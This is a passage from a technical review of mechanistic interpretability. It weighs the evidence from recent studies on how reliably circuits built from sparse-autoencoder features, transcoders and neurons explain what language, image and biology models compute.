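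In their one case study, the model correctly identified a heart cell as endothelial, the kind that lines blood vessels, from a list of its 128 highest-ranked genes. The researchers traced a strongly active feature in the last layer and found contributions from VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all closely associated with such cells. This is plausible, and association is enough for naming a cell type. But many of the circuit's features responded to other text in the prompt, and the researchers focused on the ones that responded to gene names. They also did not intervene on the features. An easy first test would have been to remove the three genes from the list and, as a control, to remove three others instead.

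### Features in a protein-folding model

Researchers have also begun to trace features in protein models. ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and laboratory measurements of protein shapes can serve as an outside check. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) trains sparse dictionaries on five of the 48 blocks that turn the sequence into a structure, and uses integrated gradients to trace how features in one block contribute to features in later ones. The researchers first compared the blocks using a similarity score on which 1 means essentially identical representations, and the middle blocks scored up to 0.96. Many links between these blocks may therefore show the same information moving forward, as in the Granny Smith circuit, so the steps where the representation changes more are better places to look for computation.

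## Whether circuits built from features hold up under test

The traces in language, image and biology models rest on three assumptions, and tests have shown that each holds only in part. The first is that features are better units for a circuit than the model's own neurons. The second is that a circuit found on some examples of a task describes how the model does the task in general. The third is that a feature is active whenever the thing it is named after is present.

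### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues needed about 50,000 neurons to match about 500 feature nodes in Gemma-2-2B. Such comparisons are one of the main arguments for training a dictionary, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the comparisons were unfair to neurons in two ways.

The first problem with earlier comparisons is that they treated the numbers in an MLP's output as neurons, although the MLP's second matrix mixes thousands of neurons into each of those numbers. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons themselves, which are the numbers between the two matrices. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors keeping them distinct during training. When they ran the grammar tasks from Marks and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100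 times smaller.

The second problem is the attribution method. Integrated gradients is noisy in deep models, so Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), which also did well in Zhong and colleagues' test with hidden rules. RelP runs the model normally but treats every nonlinear step as linear when it calculates gradients:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}$$

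Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are a neuron's activations on a prompt and its partner, and $m_{\text{linear}}$ is the metric calculated through the linear version of the model. As in an attribution graph, RelP freezes the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps. In Llama, the nonlinear function inside the MLP is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP also freezes $\sigma(x)$, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant.

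At $x = -1.28$, for example, this function reaches its lowest value, about $-0.28$. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input. RelP uses $\sigma(-1.28) \approx 0.22$ as the slope, which gives the correct contribution of $0.22 \times -1.28 \approx -0.28$.

Llama also computes each neuron's value by multiplying two numbers. If they are 3 and 2, the neuron's value is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 twice, a total of 12. RelP halves both contributions to 3, so they add up to 6.

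With both changes, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is about as compact as a circuit of features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP also needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. The researchers measured faithfulness in the original model, so the linear approximation does not inflate the scores. The result also held without paired prompts.

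However, the nodes are only MLP neurons. The attention layers keep working in full, so the 200 neurons do not completely account for the behaviour. Keeping 80% of the performance also required roughly 100,000 edges between neurons, too many for anyone to read.

### The Texas step without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to repeat Lindsey and colleagues' test, in which the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups, including Texas, Dallas, capitals and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of a different state. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in a late layer switched most of the answers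 from the capital to the state.

Two research groups found the same intermediate step, Texas, in different models using different units, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's dictionary. An auditor who worries that a result depends on the dictionary could repeat the trace with neurons, which requires no training.

Neurons are still harder to interpret than features. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand, selected 23 of the 257 by their descriptions, and chose a steering strength for each group. They already knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and an auditor without that knowledge might not have recognised the groups. Marks and colleagues' raters found features much easier to interpret than neurons, although that comparison may also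 have used the wrong kind of neuron.

The size of a feature circuit is therefore weak evidence that features are the right units. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic's paper on CLTs omits the simplest comparison, which is to run the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of CLT features. The paper reports only a version that selects neurons by how active they are.

### Models trained with sparse weights

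A developer could instead train a model whose neurons are easy to trace. In November 2025, Gao and others at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. These models differ from Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model, which limits how many neurons are active at a time. When Gao and others removed the parts a simple task did not need, the remaining circuits often had nodes with a clear meaning and few connections between them.

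The circuits in a weight-sparse model consist of its real weights, so there is no dictionary and no error node. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and Gao and others had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An auditor usually has to examine a model that someone else trained in the ordinary way, and Gao and others reported only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

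### Whether a circuit recurs and belongs to its task

A faithful circuit might still fit only the examples used to find it, or consist of parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure both possibilities. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they find the units with the highest attribution, usually the top 10%, and call this set $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these sets. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

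$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they ablate a task's own circuit and record how far accuracy on the task falls. They then ablate the other tasks' circuits one at a time and average the resulting falls in accuracy on the original task. The specificity gap is the first fall minus this average. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing other circuits lowers it by 30 on average, the gap is 30 points.

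The six tasks are addition, logical expressions, working out which of two named people receives something, looking up an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions. The table gives results for five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

| Units | Reuse, integrated gradients | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, integrated gradients | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
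| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The reuse figures are medians. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are consistent across examples but barely specific to any one task, because most tasks depend on the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Circuits made of neurons are task-specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next.

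Features might have combined the two advantages, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with 425,984 SAE features (16,384 at each of 26 layers). Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for heads and MLPs. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, almost the same as the 29.7% for neurons. Larger dictionaries, tested on three of the tasks, did not increase reuse. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one model.

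The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers defined the top 10%. They took a tenth of all 239,616 neurons, but a tenth of only those features with a nonzero score, which numbered between about 10,700 and 31,100 per example, so the feature circuits started from a pool 8 to 22 times smaller. Even so, removing the small feature circuits did about as much damage as removing the large neuron circuits, which favours features.

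Removing a circuit that is specific to one task can still harm performance on others. Removing another task's feature circuit lowered accuracy on addition, colours and the science questions by 26 to 31% of its original value. An auditor who removes unwanted features from a general-purpose model, as SHIFT does for a classifier, should expect some damage to the model's other abilities and test for it.

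### What low reuse means

Circuits can have low reuse without being noise. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be practically zero. A sensible mechanism can also have low reuse. Suppose a model adds with separate features for each digit, and on every prompt two of its ten important features are general arithmetic features. Only those two recur, so reuse is 20%, although each circuit is correct. The measure also counts two features with the same role as different units, while a person reading an attribution graph would group them.

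For the task with two names, a circuit averaged over many prompts would contain the features for the sentence template but miss those that produce the answer. Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples, and Gemma-2-2B still answered every question correctly. When they instead removed each example's own top features, the log probability of the correct name fell by at least 12, making the name over 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the template and that the features that select the name vary between examples. Marks and colleagues avoided some of this problem by leaving the early, word-specific layers out of their faithfulness tests.

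The two attribution methods also disagree about which units matter, which is a more serious problem for an auditor. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of units they share by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLPs, and 0.16 for neurons. With integrated gradients, the circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the algorithm can change a circuit more than changing the task does.

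These results refute the claim that a single graph is "the circuit" for a task. They weaken a claim about one answer much less, such as that the model used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, because the auditor can test that claim on the same prompt. To extend the claim to other prompts, the auditor has to trace a sample of them and report how often the step appears.

### Features that miss their own concept

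A dictionary's feature for a concept can also stay inactive on some of the clearest examples of that concept. Chanin and others described one cause, which they call absorption. Suppose a model represents text about algebra with two perpendicular directions, one for mathematics and one for algebra, each with strength 1. A dictionary could use a feature for each, with activations that sum to 2, or a single algebra feature that points between the two directions, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both options reconstruct the representation equally well, but the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours a "mathematics" feature that is active on geometry and calculus but not on algebra.

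An auditor who removes this mathematics feature will find that the model still does algebra, and may wrongly conclude that algebra does not depend on mathematical knowledge. The exception for algebra is also hard to notice, because a feature is named only from passages on which it is active.

Splitting is a related problem. A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, so a single node in one circuit can become five in another. In 2025, Leask and others compared SAEs of different sizes and found that larger ones contain some new information but also many features that only redivide what a smaller SAE already had. They also trained a dictionary on another dictionary's feature directions, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". No dictionary size seems to yield indivisible units, so the number of nodes or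 steps in a circuit is weak evidence of how the model itself divides the computation.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss relevant text. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active, without any description of the feature, and asked it for ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the feature is active. To check whether the new passages were fair tests, they asked people to judge 62 on which a feature was inactive. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages on which the feature was active.

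Of the features tested in an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Most features with a clear meaning are therefore fairly reliable, but not all are. The true share of unreliable features may be higher, because only about a fifth of the sampled features could be tested. The others were too rare or did not activate on short excerpts. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven types of SAE compared.

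### Losing a place in the top k

In a TopK SAE, a feature can also become inactive because others rank higher, as in Ding and colleagues' transcoders. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on GPT-2 by rewording texts without changing their meaning. In one case, a feature held rank 128, the lowest that stays active, and became inactive when the rewording moved it to rank 155.

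In separate tests, raising the number of active features, $k$, from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs) from 64.5% to 49.7%, while increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so a developer who chooses a dictionary by its reconstruction error may choose one with less reliable features. The problem affects ordinary features too, because in the largest dictionary with $k = 128$, the average feature can be active on only about 1% of tokens.

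Tian and colleagues found that dictionary size does matter, but their SAEs were much larger, with 65,000 to a million features in the main comparison. Huang and colleagues' own results for Gemma-2-9B also suggest that size has a small effect. With $k$ fixed at 64, sensitivity fell from 67.2% to 64.7% when the dictionary was four times larger.

Among active features, 94.1% of those closest to the cutoff became inactive after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. An auditor can therefore calculate how far each feature in a circuit is above the cutoff and treat a small margin as a warning sign.

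Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B)\big]_+$$

Here $a_i(x')$ is the score of a feature on the reworded text, $B$ summarises the scores just below the cutoff, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The term penalises any feature that was active on the original text but whose score on the reworded text does not exceed $B$ by at least $\gamma$. On new texts, the term raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

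Part of the gain in GPT-2 may not reflect better recognition of meaning. After the repair, features active on a text were more likely to stay active on its rewording, but also more likely to be active on the rewording of an unrelated text. The difference between the two rose only from 0.238 to 0.248. The test averaged each text's activations over all its tokens, while the SAEs were trained on single tokens, so the figures may not apply directly to a circuit.

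### Whether effects add up

Each feature in a circuit usually has its own score, but these scores are useful for predicting the effect of intervening on several features at once only if the individual effects roughly add up. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, for example, removing just one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the answer.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed random subsets of them, and measured the model's behaviour $g(S)$ with the remaining set $S$. They then fitted a model in which each feature has a fixed effect:

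$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in $g$ that the best such sum does not explain. In the two-feature example, the behaviour is 0 when both features are absent and 1 otherwise. The best sum predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, so it leaves a third of the variation unexplained.

Real features did much better than this when the researchers removed them. Over 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the sums ranked unseen subsets almost correctly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.978. Allowing for interactions between pairs raised it to 0.996. The researchers also replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same directions and had the same total. The features had a smaller residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations, such as 2% compared with 12%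 for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that SAEs find better directions than an arbitrary choice would, although the study doesn't compare them with neurons.

Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its responses to 1,400 exam questions. The sum of individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the correlation fell to 0.59. Including the effects of pairs raised the correlation to 0.78 but still left 39% unexplained. An auditor who has tested several steering directions one at a time therefore still has to test them together. The removal results are more reassuring, but they cover 16 features at a single layer, while a circuit can contain hundreds of features that affect one another across layers.

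### Naming a feature from its circuit

A circuit can also help correct the names of its features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed two methods for transcoders that rely less on the passages where a feature is most active. The first, WeightLens, finds candidate tokens in a feature's weights, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for Polish surnames, and adds tokens from earlier features strongly connected to it. It then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, the descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those written by a language model. But WeightLens could describe only 25% of features in Llama-3.2-1B, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 59% in GPT-2, because the others depend on context.

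For those, CircuitLens traces the activation back through the attention heads and hides every word that did not contribute. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was active on many unrelated things. The contributing words included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature marks something the text has already mentioned. CircuitLens also checks which next words a feature promotes. Another feature was active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly produced phrases such as "the basis of".

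The method then groups passages by which earlier features and attention heads activated the feature, and a language model describes each group separately. This produces more precise labels than a single list of passages could. In layer 7, the average feature had 4.5 groups, which suggests that many features are active for several different reasons, so one name is often too simple.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested whether steering with a feature changes the output in the way its description implies. Scores were low for every method, even those that produced better labels. They suggest that other features often serve the same function, so changing one has little effect. An auditor testing a feature's effect should therefore also try changing it together with related features.

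### Comparison with simpler methods

Features that capture a model's concepts well should also help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE features did not help detect harmful intent in users' requests, in a test that included kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes that used SAE features, and SAEs trained on chats closed only about half of the gap.

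The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. It later argued for choosing concrete tasks with measurable results and trying the simplest methods first. Before the end of 2025, it still released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models.

The best reply is that detecting a known concept is the wrong test, because people use dictionaries to find concepts nobody thought to label, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. DeepMind's team itself found SAEs useful for noticing flaws in its datasets. But AuditBench tested discovery, and its SAE tool also did worse than simple prompting. Dictionaries plausibly have an advantage in discovery, though auditors have to demonstrate it against simpler methods in each kind of audit.

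An auditor cannot use a circuit to prove that a model does not use a concept, because the relevant feature may be absorbed, missing or just below a cutoff, and a cross-layer transcoder can skip a real step. Nor can a circuit prove how a model handles a whole task, because circuits vary so much between examples and attribution methods. Despite these problems, a claim that the model used a certain step to reach a certain answer can still hold if an intervention in the original model changes the answer as predicted.

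In that case, the evidence comes from the intervention, which the circuit helped the auditor choose. A circuit with imperfect units and labels can still help with that choice, as neurons did in the Texas example. It will help less if the auditor traces only features that already have familiar labels, as in Kendiukhov's first biological circuits.
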